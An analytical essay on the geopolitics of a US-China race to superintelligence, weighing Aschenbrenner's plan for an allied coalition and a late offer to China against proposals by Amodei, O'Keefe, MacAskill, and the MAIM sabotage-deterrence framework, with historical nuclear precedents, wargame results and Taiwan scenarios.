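Competition between American companies limits how much of the national lead any one of them can use for safety. The United States might be nine months ahead of China while its leading company is only two months ahead of its closest American rival. That company could use at most two months for safety before the rival caught up.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that competition between Western companies is easier to manage than competition between countries, because a single law can apply to all the companies. A law or a government project could therefore let the country use its whole lead to work on safety, but only if the government were willing to slow down.

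Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because the country could give some of it up and still be ahead. But when President Trump dismissed a slowdown in September, he said he wanted to keep the American lead and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, The Standard reports. The Pentagon has also pushed against caution. In February, it reportedly told Anthropic to roll back safeguards on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract, according to Tech Newsday.

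Congress could still require companies to wait. Lotz reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

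## The coalition of democracies and the offer to China

A long lead would also give the United States something to bargain with. Aschenbrenner wants it to share superintelligence with two groups of countries on different terms. A few close allies would help build it. A much larger group, eventually including China, would get some of the benefits in return for not building their own superintelligence.

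He gives the coalition and the offer to China only a few paragraphs, though his plan cannot end well without them. He treats a government project as inevitable but thinks governments can still choose who joins it and what to offer everyone else.

### The two tiers

Situational Awareness models the inner alliance on the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else unless both agreed. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their chip industries, and NATO members and other close democratic allies for their broader industrial base. The coalition would have more talent and money than the United States alone, and he expects it to control the whole supply chain.

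He also expects the allies to restrain American power. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over using the bomb, so a strict copy of it would do that. But he does not say whether Britain or Japan could veto an American cyberattack on China, and he wants the largest data centres to be in the United States, where the allies could not easily stop anyone from using them.

The wider offer is modeled on Cold War nuclear policy. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a U.S. program to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes that technology and inspects how countries use it. Under the nonproliferation treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons and kept the right to nuclear power. Aschenbrenner would offer a similar exchange to a broad group of countries, including non-democracies.

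### The terms for China

The offer to China, put together from two chapters, has two terms on each side.

The United States would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs. But when Aschenbrenner describes the offer to countries in general, he promises only that the coalition would not use superintelligence offensively against them. The difference would matter a great deal to the Communist Party, because the narrower promise would rule out an attack but might still let the United States help Chinese dissidents organise or break through China's internet censorship.

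The United States would also share the "peaceful benefits" of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner does not list them or say how much China would get. Sharing cures for diseases would be an easy decision, but robots, new materials and advanced chips could also have military uses, and Washington would presumably decide which of them to share.

In return, China would give up its own superintelligence project. Aschenbrenner mentions no end date, so China could depend on American systems indefinitely. China would also accept safety rules for the AI it used and limits on dual-use (civilian and military) technology.

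He would make China the offer "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". China would then know that it could not win, so it would have to negotiate. He gives no date for the offer to other countries, but it would make sense to approach them earlier, before they helped China or started their own projects.

### How other plans would treat China

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called the entente strategy his best guess at the time for how to keep democracies ahead. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries that supported it. This would isolate its worst adversaries until they too were better off giving up the competition.

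The proposal in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, July 2024) relies more on controlling chips than on winning a race. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Countries that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and large data centres. O'Keefe would admit most states that accepted the terms, but he left undecided whether to include non-democracies.

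The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more concrete plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine founding countries would fund a single project and contract out the technical work to AI companies. He based the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that a small group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. He describes the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

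| Plan | Core group | What other countries get | When | What China must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | US government project with close democratic allies | Peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack | For China, once the US is clearly winning | Give up its own project, accept safety rules and dual-use limits |
| Amodei | Coalition of democracies working with AI companies | Benefits of powerful AI | As the coalition grows, with its worst adversaries last | Stop competing with the democracies |
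| O'Keefe | US and allies that dominate the chip supply chain | Benefits and access to chips | From the start | Regulate its developers, if admitted |
| MacAskill | Nine founding countries, with the US holding 52% | Shares, cheap access, AI trade and respect for sovereignty | From the start | Stop training frontier models outside the project, whether or not it joins |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want democracies to reach military superiority first, but they would leave the Chinese government in very different positions. Amodei would reward countries for supporting a strategy "to promote democracy". He also hopes democracies can provide information channels that autocracies cannot block, and AI that helps dissidents undermine repressive governments. These aims are hard to reconcile with noninterference. People in China might prefer Amodei's version, but the Party would have much less reason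 to accept it. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and Beijing could easily read it the same way.

O'Keefe's plan has the advantage of relying on leverage that already exists. By his figures, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. They could offer countries subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity, training or cash, and the recipients would help decide which. But he warns that China would seriously weaken the arrangement if it built an independent chip industry and did not join. Huawei is short of chips, so the leverage remains, though it may not last many years.

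His plan also works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them honestly. But Aschenbrenner predicts a government project, and a government might be much less strict with its own project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes both ideas: countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips, and an American-led partnership with allies could carry out the largest training runs.

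Forethought's plan restrains the United States the most. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so if every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds required.

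China would get less from this plan than from most partnerships between great powers. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and he would keep Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. But he leaves China off the list too, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. If China stopped training frontier models without joining, it would share in the 10 per cent of the equity that he reserves for countries in good standing. He would distribute half of that equally among countries and half by population. With about a sixth of the world's people, China would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity. It could buy more by joining, but the United States would still have a majority.

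### Why China might not believe the offer

War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can sincerely offer good terms today, but no court can hold it to them once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state expects this and may fight while it still has a chance. This can happen even if both sides are rational and well informed.

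A decisive advantage would let the United States enforce China's promises under Aschenbrenner's offer, but China would be unable to enforce the American ones. The United States could cut off the benefits or destroy the data centres if China secretly restarted its project, while China could do little if the United States stopped sharing benefits or tried to overthrow the Party.

A simple calculation shows how much China would need to trust the United States to accept the offer. Suppose that preventing American dominance is worth 1 to China, and that a failed attempt or a broken American promise is worth 0. If China resists, it succeeds with probability p, and resisting reduces its payoff by c. A deal that the United States keeps is worth v. If China thinks the United States will keep its word with probability q, it should accept when qv ≥ p − c, or q ≥ (p − c)/v. The table uses c = 0.1, and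 its numbers are invented.

| China's chance of success if it resists | Trust needed if a kept deal is worth 0.5 | Trust needed if a kept deal is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, China should accept even a promise it does not believe at all, because it has nothing to gain by resisting. Aschenbrenner would make his offer in this situation, so he is right that China would probably negotiate. But the United States would then have less reason to offer good terms or keep them. The United States needs the deal most when China can still do serious damage, and China would then need a good reason to trust the United States.

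A late offer also does nothing to reassure China beforehand. As the American lead grew, Chinese leaders might realize that they would soon have to accept whatever Washington proposed. They would have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to attack or sabotage the American project. And a government that signed only because it had no choice might cheat at the first opportunity.

Aschenbrenner's condition that American victory be "clear" creates another difficulty. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals do not, and have reasons to exaggerate or hide it. China cannot see unreleased American models, so it would not know exactly how far behind it was. To convince Beijing, Washington might have to reveal capabilities it wanted to keep secret. In September 2026 President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year and said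 some people put it at two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most outside estimates were much shorter. If the two governments disagreed that much about the American lead in the endgame, China might reject an offer that the United States thought China had to accept.

Trump also said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He treats the lead as a reason not to share, but Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to be most generous when its lead is greatest. Trump was talking about the present competition, and a later president might take a different view.

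Chinese leaders have other reasons for doubt. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. China is far stronger than either country was, but Aschenbrenner proposes making the offer only once that strength can no longer protect it.

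### What could make the promise credible

A surviving Chinese nuclear arsenal would make an American promise to leave the Party in power more credible than any treaty could, because the United States would have to keep that promise. But Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents, which would remove China's best protection against a broken promise. If he is wrong, the United States could not dictate terms in the way he imagines.

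The United States could instead leave China's deterrent intact by limiting its own missile defences. It made such a promise to the Soviet Union in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and kept it for thirty years. It withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and no country could rival American power. The treaty allowed withdrawal, but this is the kind of change Fearon's argument predicts when power shifts.

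Another option is to give China valuable things early, while it can still resist. Chips, factories and trained models would protect China best against American bad faith, because they would remain useful if the United States later changed its mind. But O'Keefe warns against sharing assets that a country could keep after leaving the agreement, because it could use them to build the systems the agreement forbids. Medicines and food technology carry less risk, but they would give China little protection. The two governments could reduce the danger by exchanging small concessions over several years, but they would have to start well before anyone had won the race.

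Shared technical control could restrain the United States more directly. MacAskill worries that the country might take over the project's data centres once it had AGI, so he would put half of them abroad and give every founding government access to kill switches. He would also encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless six founders agreed.

These measures were designed for the project's partners and would protect China only indirectly. Five of the nine founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence closely, and they would need only one more founder to unlock the model. China could ask for its own kill switch and part of the encrypted model, but the United States would be very reluctant to agree, since China could then shut down the project at any time. The United States might also secretly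 copy the model or train another one, so China would still need a way to inspect American data centres.

There are better precedents for a strong state that restrains itself. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of major wars sometimes limit their own power through institutions, because other states then accept their leadership more willingly. He thought democracies could do this more credibly, since outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their governments. After 1945 the United States gave its allies a real voice in NATO and helped rebuild its defeated enemies. This lends some support to Aschenbrenner's preference for a democratic winner. But the United States wanted those countries' help against the Soviet Union, and it would need much less help from anyone after winning the race he describes.

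Stronger limits on power inside the United States would help too. A president who needed the consent of Congress, the courts and allied governments to use superintelligence against China would find it harder to break a promise. Amodei published a second long essay in January 2026. His central demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, was that democracies avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Enforceable laws of this kind would reassure Beijing more than a statement of good intentions.

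### What happened with nuclear weapons

Situational Awareness claims that the United States, backed by its military power, offered peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, and that this is the only approach that has worked. The history supports a similar offer to most countries, but gives much less support to Aschenbrenner's inner alliance or his offer to China.

Britain was the junior partner in the Quebec Agreement and within three years lost most of what it had gained. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement because Roosevelt had kept it secret. Senator Brien McMahon later told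 Churchill that he would not have proposed the restriction if he had known about the agreement.

In 1948 Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb. It had already decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. An ally that contributes scientists and factories to an American project should therefore worry about what happens when the project succeeds. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved, which would avoid part of this problem, but he chose a secret pact as his model. A public treaty approved by the Senate would be safer for the allies.

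The closest precedent for the offer to China is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The authority would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working.

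The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first. It also objected to inspections and to losing its veto. Stalin already had a bomb project under way, which succeeded in 1949. Moscow would have had to stop that project and trust the United States to give up its monopoly afterwards. Aschenbrenner would give Beijing much the same choice.

He could fairly answer that the American monopoly was not decisive. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, the Soviet army was very large, and Stalin had good reason to think he could catch up. China might have no such hope against superintelligence. The Baruch Plan is therefore poor evidence about what a clearly beaten rival would do. It still strongly suggests that a state will refuse such an offer while it expects to catch up, and Washington could easily mistake a temporary lead for a final one.

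The treaty that succeeded came much later and under different conditions. The Soviet Union had the bomb before Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, and it was a founding member of the IAEA. In August 1967 it and the United States submitted identical drafts of a nonproliferation treaty. By then each could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries, especially West Germany, from getting nuclear weapons. They agreed to restrict other countries while keeping their own arsenals.

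Most countries accepted, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and North Korea left. India's 1974 nuclear test illustrates O'Keefe's worry about benefits that a country can misuse. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's offer would instead put China in a position like that of the countries without them. A deal closer to the nuclear one would let both the United States and China keep advanced AI and cooperate to restrict everyone else, but he wants a large American lead to avoid that kind of parity.

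### The coalition in 2025 and 2026

No government has formed the alliance that Aschenbrenner describes. The closest equivalent is Pax Silica, an American-led group that seeks to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other supplies AI needs. It held its founding summit in Washington in December 2025. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*.

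Pax Silica grew quickly, and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan after a second summit in June 2026. He reports criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about its members, since it excludes Canada and Mexico, but he still thinks it is well placed for its purpose. Taiwan supports the declaration but has not signed it, and the declaration does not seem to be binding like a treaty, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

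On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration includes a shared approach to protecting AI technology and infrastructure, and its signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

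This group includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies whose rulers voters cannot remove, and Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959, so it is not a coalition of democracies. These countries bring money, energy or trade links, which matter more to a supply-chain agreement than their political systems do. Aschenbrenner would share benefits with such countries, but he warned against building the largest data centres "in dictatorships that offer easy money".

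Pax Silica also has a different purpose. Its members plan working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). None of these groups is meant to build superintelligence jointly or decide who may use it. Pax Silica could become part of the coalition Aschenbrenner wants, because controls on smuggling and theft could help preserve an American lead. But its members have not pooled their researchers or computers and have no veto over what American companies build.

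Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, presents it as part of a race. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he called for victory in innovation, market share and supply chains, and complained that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". According to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he told Congress that the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". He was warning about China, but an ally that relies on American chips and models could worry about the United States for the same reason.

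American policy has already given allies cause for that worry. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, limited chip exports and restricted the storage of advanced models abroad. It divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under an arms embargo, and a large middle group (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The middle group included Poland, a NATO member, and five of the nine partners that later signed the San Francisco Declaration: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission publicly objected that the rule treated EU members differently. In May, before the rule's main provisions took effect, the Trump administration decided to scrap it. This pleased many of these countries but also showed how quickly their access could change with a new president.

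The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the general approach as a "strategy of control", which keeps the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. Such a club makes theft and leaks less likely, but it gives countries outside it a reason to support other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Countries inside it may also want more than a promise of access. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies first form their own bloc and then negotiate with the United States. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need, or several countries could start a joint AI company modelled on Airbus. Such threats might damage the alliance, but after what happened to Britain in 1946, it would be reasonable for the allies to settle the terms while their help is still needed.

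China has so far received neither side of Aschenbrenner's bargain. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groups, VOA reports. A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States will continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

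Beijing has been preparing to do without American supplies. Its officials may have steered companies away from Nvidia mainly to help Chinese chipmakers, but they would have had less reason to turn away licensed chips if they had expected the United States to keep supplying China.

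## Attack or sabotage by the side that is losing

If the Chinese government distrusted the American offer, it could try to stop the American project instead of waiting for terms. In a note to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because the first country to reach superintelligence would still need time to build the missile defences or drone swarms that the software could design. Until it had built them, its rivals could still hurt it, so they would have a short time to disable its computers.

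The United States could be exposed to attack for the whole of a two-year lead if armed forces took longer than that to adopt the new weapons, as the history of radio suggests they might. The United States would have a similar reason to strike first, because a Chinese project close behind could still overtake it.

### Why a wide lead invites attack

Katzke and Futerman use Aschenbrenner's admission to argue against racing. Nuclear powers avoid war with each other largely because neither can disarm the other. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike, and Chinese strategists also want both sides to remain vulnerable. If superintelligence would end that vulnerability, China and Russia could reasonably see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence.

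China could stop a US superintelligence project without starting an all-out nuclear war. It could attack data centres and chip factories by hacking, with conventional missiles or, at the extreme, with small nuclear weapons. It would be betting that Washington would not risk American cities by retaliating with full force. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options make an attack more likely because they look less dangerous to the side considering them.

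Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal American models, it can keep up and the United States loses its lead. If it can't steal them, it has more reason to attack. Moving the work to a few guarded sites makes theft harder but an attack easier, because there are fewer targets to hit.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all of them:

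- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. A project this large would be hard to hide, because China could watch its construction sites, electricity use, suppliers and researchers.
- China might think it could still win. The race would then have to be close, with no time to spare for safety.

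Their first point leaves out a reason to hurry even if China is not yet racing. Aschenbrenner wants to build a lead before China takes superintelligence seriously. But he also expects China to notice well before the end, so an early lead would only postpone the danger.

Katzke and Futerman's third point leaves out other reasons for restraint. China might expect to lose and still hold back because it feared nuclear retaliation, doubted an attack would work, or thought the United States would leave it alone after winning. They give good reasons to think that a wider lead makes an attack more likely, but they do not show how likely.

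### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

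Under MAIM, a state would have little reason to seek sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. Rivals would also have a reason to intervene if they thought the project might lose control of its AI, since that could kill them too.

A rival would escalate in steps. It would start with espionage to find out what the project was doing, then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centres or their power supply, and after that bomb them. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

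Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence for much the same reason as Katzke and Futerman. China could see the site by satellite, and they do not expect China to wait for the winner to dictate terms. To keep threats of sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect them. This would deliberately leave the American project vulnerable, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to lock it down.

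### Whether the threat would work

China would first have to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable but AI improves in small steps. China may not think any single step is worth a war. It also might not be able to tell from outside how capable an American system is.

Hendrycks has proposed a specific red line, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He expects this stage to last for months, long enough for a rival to find the project and disrupt it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this stage might pass much faster, and that a rival who waited until it began would have almost no room for error. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and it would prefer governments to stop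 advanced AI much earlier.

Automation has been gradual so far. When Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was helping to build its own successors, people were still working alongside it, and an outside government would have struggled to tell when the line had been crossed. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the argument is circular. A state is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening to attack, but its threat is convincing only if it can already tell when the other side has crossed the line.

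MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can restart from an earlier copy after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. American computers are also spread over many sites and run by different companies, which could switch them off before an attack reached them all.

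Delaying the leader might be enough for a rival close behind. If progress slows in proportion to lost computing power, destroying half of America's AI computers would turn a year of remaining work into two. That would wipe out a seven-month lead but only half of a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner's larger lead would protect the United States from modest sabotage, but if China were determined to catch up, it would have to do much more damage, and might have to bomb data centres.

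Deterrence by denial means convincing the other side that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening separate harm if the project goes ahead. In MIRI's account, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) begins as denial, but if sabotage only buys time, the threat has to grow to include attacks on the wider economy or the armed forces, which are more likely to start a war.

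The United States could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Instead of accepting MAIM, the United States could harden its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

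In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds that a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability once AI does its own research, so even a rival close behind would have a strong motive to act. These arguments answer the doubts about motive much better than the doubts about detection and success.

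Two other proposals would make attacks less useful instead of relying on them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

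Resilience is useful against limited sabotage, but the Cold War comparison has a weakness. Missiles that can survive an attack let their owner retaliate, and both sides can have them without threatening to disarm each other. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a data centre that survives an attack could go on to produce the means of disarming the attacker. Hardening data centres would then frighten China more than reassure it, unless China had a similar project or a nuclear deterrent it could still trust.

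### How much risk a losing state would accept

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and how they apply to AGI. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be worse off later. The paper covers states that might fight to secure the advantages of AGI and those that might fight to deny them to a rival.

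Whether the losing side attacks depends largely on what it expects to happen if it does nothing, whether an attack would work, and how likely an attack is to cause nuclear war. In a simple model, China values staying independent at 1, American domination at 0, and nuclear war at −1. If China leaves the American project alone, it expects domination with probability d. An attack leads to nuclear war with probability n. If there is no war, the attack removes the danger of domination with probability s and otherwise leaves it at d.

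For China, waiting is worth 1 − d and attacking is worth (1 − n)(1 − d + sd) − n, so attacking is better when n is less than sd/(sd + 2 − d). The table gives this limit for invented values of s and d.

| Chance of domination if China waits | Chance that an attack removes the danger | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% |
| 30% | 50% | 8% |
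| 30% | 20% | 3% |

A government that was nearly certain that its rival would dominate it might accept a high risk of nuclear war to prevent that. It would accept a much lower risk if it thought its nuclear deterrent would survive, or if it doubted that sabotage would work. The model leaves out the harm from a war that stays conventional. Including that harm would lower the risk of nuclear war that the government would accept in each case.

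Most governments that have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme had at least some of these doubts. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first atomic test in 1949, although some Americans wanted to. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow, but President Johnson decided against it. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, but they did not attack either.

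Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. After the 1981 attack, Iraq moved its work into secret facilities and spent far more on it, so the attack may have strengthened the programme it was meant to stop.

This record suggests that China would be very reluctant to bomb data centres in the United States, but it is weaker evidence about a race for superintelligence. Although American leaders disliked the prospect of a Chinese bomb, few expected it to give China control of the United States. If both sides believed Aschenbrenner, China would have much more to lose by waiting than the United States did then.

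China might also misjudge the situation, because outsiders cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that each side could enter a war expecting to win, and that secret hacking could leave one side weaker than it knew. A government that feared a disarming strike, even mistakenly, could be quick to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis. A weaker state might also hand some launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. That would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even without a deliberate attack.

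### What happened in simulated races

Nobody has observed a real race to superintelligence, but people have simulated one in a role-playing game called *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies.

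Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep some of its decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The game tracks each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and hacking power. At the end, teams may deploy an AI advanced enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe.

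In "quite a few" games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. For example, China and the Chinese company Tencent might discover that Google's parent company was close to success and try to hack its project. Some games ended in conventional war, and in a few the players used nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush. Hidden hacking capabilities could be more destabilising than troops, which the other teams could see.

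The games are also relevant to Aschenbrenner's hope that the winner will use its lead for safety. Facilitators almost always offered teams the chance to wait before deploying their AI. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, though many players knew about the dangers and some worked on them.

The three facilitators became more worried about war as they ran more games. They came to think that a good outcome often requires a promise, made before anyone wins, to respect other countries' independence. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such a promise protected Western countries. Their views support Aschenbrenner's idea of guaranteeing noninterference, but not his plan to wait to offer it until the United States is clearly winning.

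We should not treat the games as an estimate of how likely war is. The facilitators helped design the game, decided what the players' actions achieved, and later wrote the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and do not say how many ended in an attack. Most players came from groups already interested in AI, and nearly half the games took place in Britain. Many players found it easier to portray Western governments and companies than Chinese ones.

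The stakes were also imaginary. By the paper's totals, a game lasted between four and five hours, and a player who started a war in the last turn faced none of its consequences. Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that the losing side regularly resorts to direct military conflict, which is too strong a reading of "quite a few". The games do show that informed people, placed in a race and told that the winner may dominate everyone, often think of attacking without prompting. They also reveal steps that a written plan can miss, such as a leader losing its advantage at the last moment because it neglected security.

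MIRI reports a similar result from two tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI's author had not yet seen military strikes halt AI development either.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States, by invading Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Aschenbrenner compares this to most of the world's uranium having been in Berlin in 1960. He expects AGI around 2027, and notes that many analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. Being ready doesn't mean China plans to invade, but he sees a real chance that the race will end during a world war.

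Taiwan is the most likely place for the race to lead to fighting. China has wanted the island since long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so it would not need to accept Aschenbrenner's premises to attack. It could also begin with a blockade, which is easier to adjust or call off than a missile strike on Virginia or Texas. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would defend Taiwan, so Chinese leaders might persuade themselves that it would stay out.

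In around a third of the most recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, China invaded Taiwan and took TSMC's factories, mainly to gain computing power or deny it to others. This set American companies back significantly, and sometimes China got the factories working again. Restarting them in reality would be very hard, because they need machines, parts and materials from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, as well as engineers willing to work for an occupying army.

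Yet the games' facilitators concluded that Taiwan often came up without deciding the outcome. A blockade stops new chips from arriving but leaves existing data centres running. By Aschenbrenner's figures, computing power accounts for about half of the growth in effective compute, so a year without new chips would set American labs back roughly six months. If Chinese progress did not slow, that would nearly close the gap of late 2026 but erase only a quarter of a two-year lead. A blockade would also come too late to stop a project that was about to finish. China would gain most from a blockade in the middle of the race, before anyone was clearly losing and before Aschenbrenner would make his offer.

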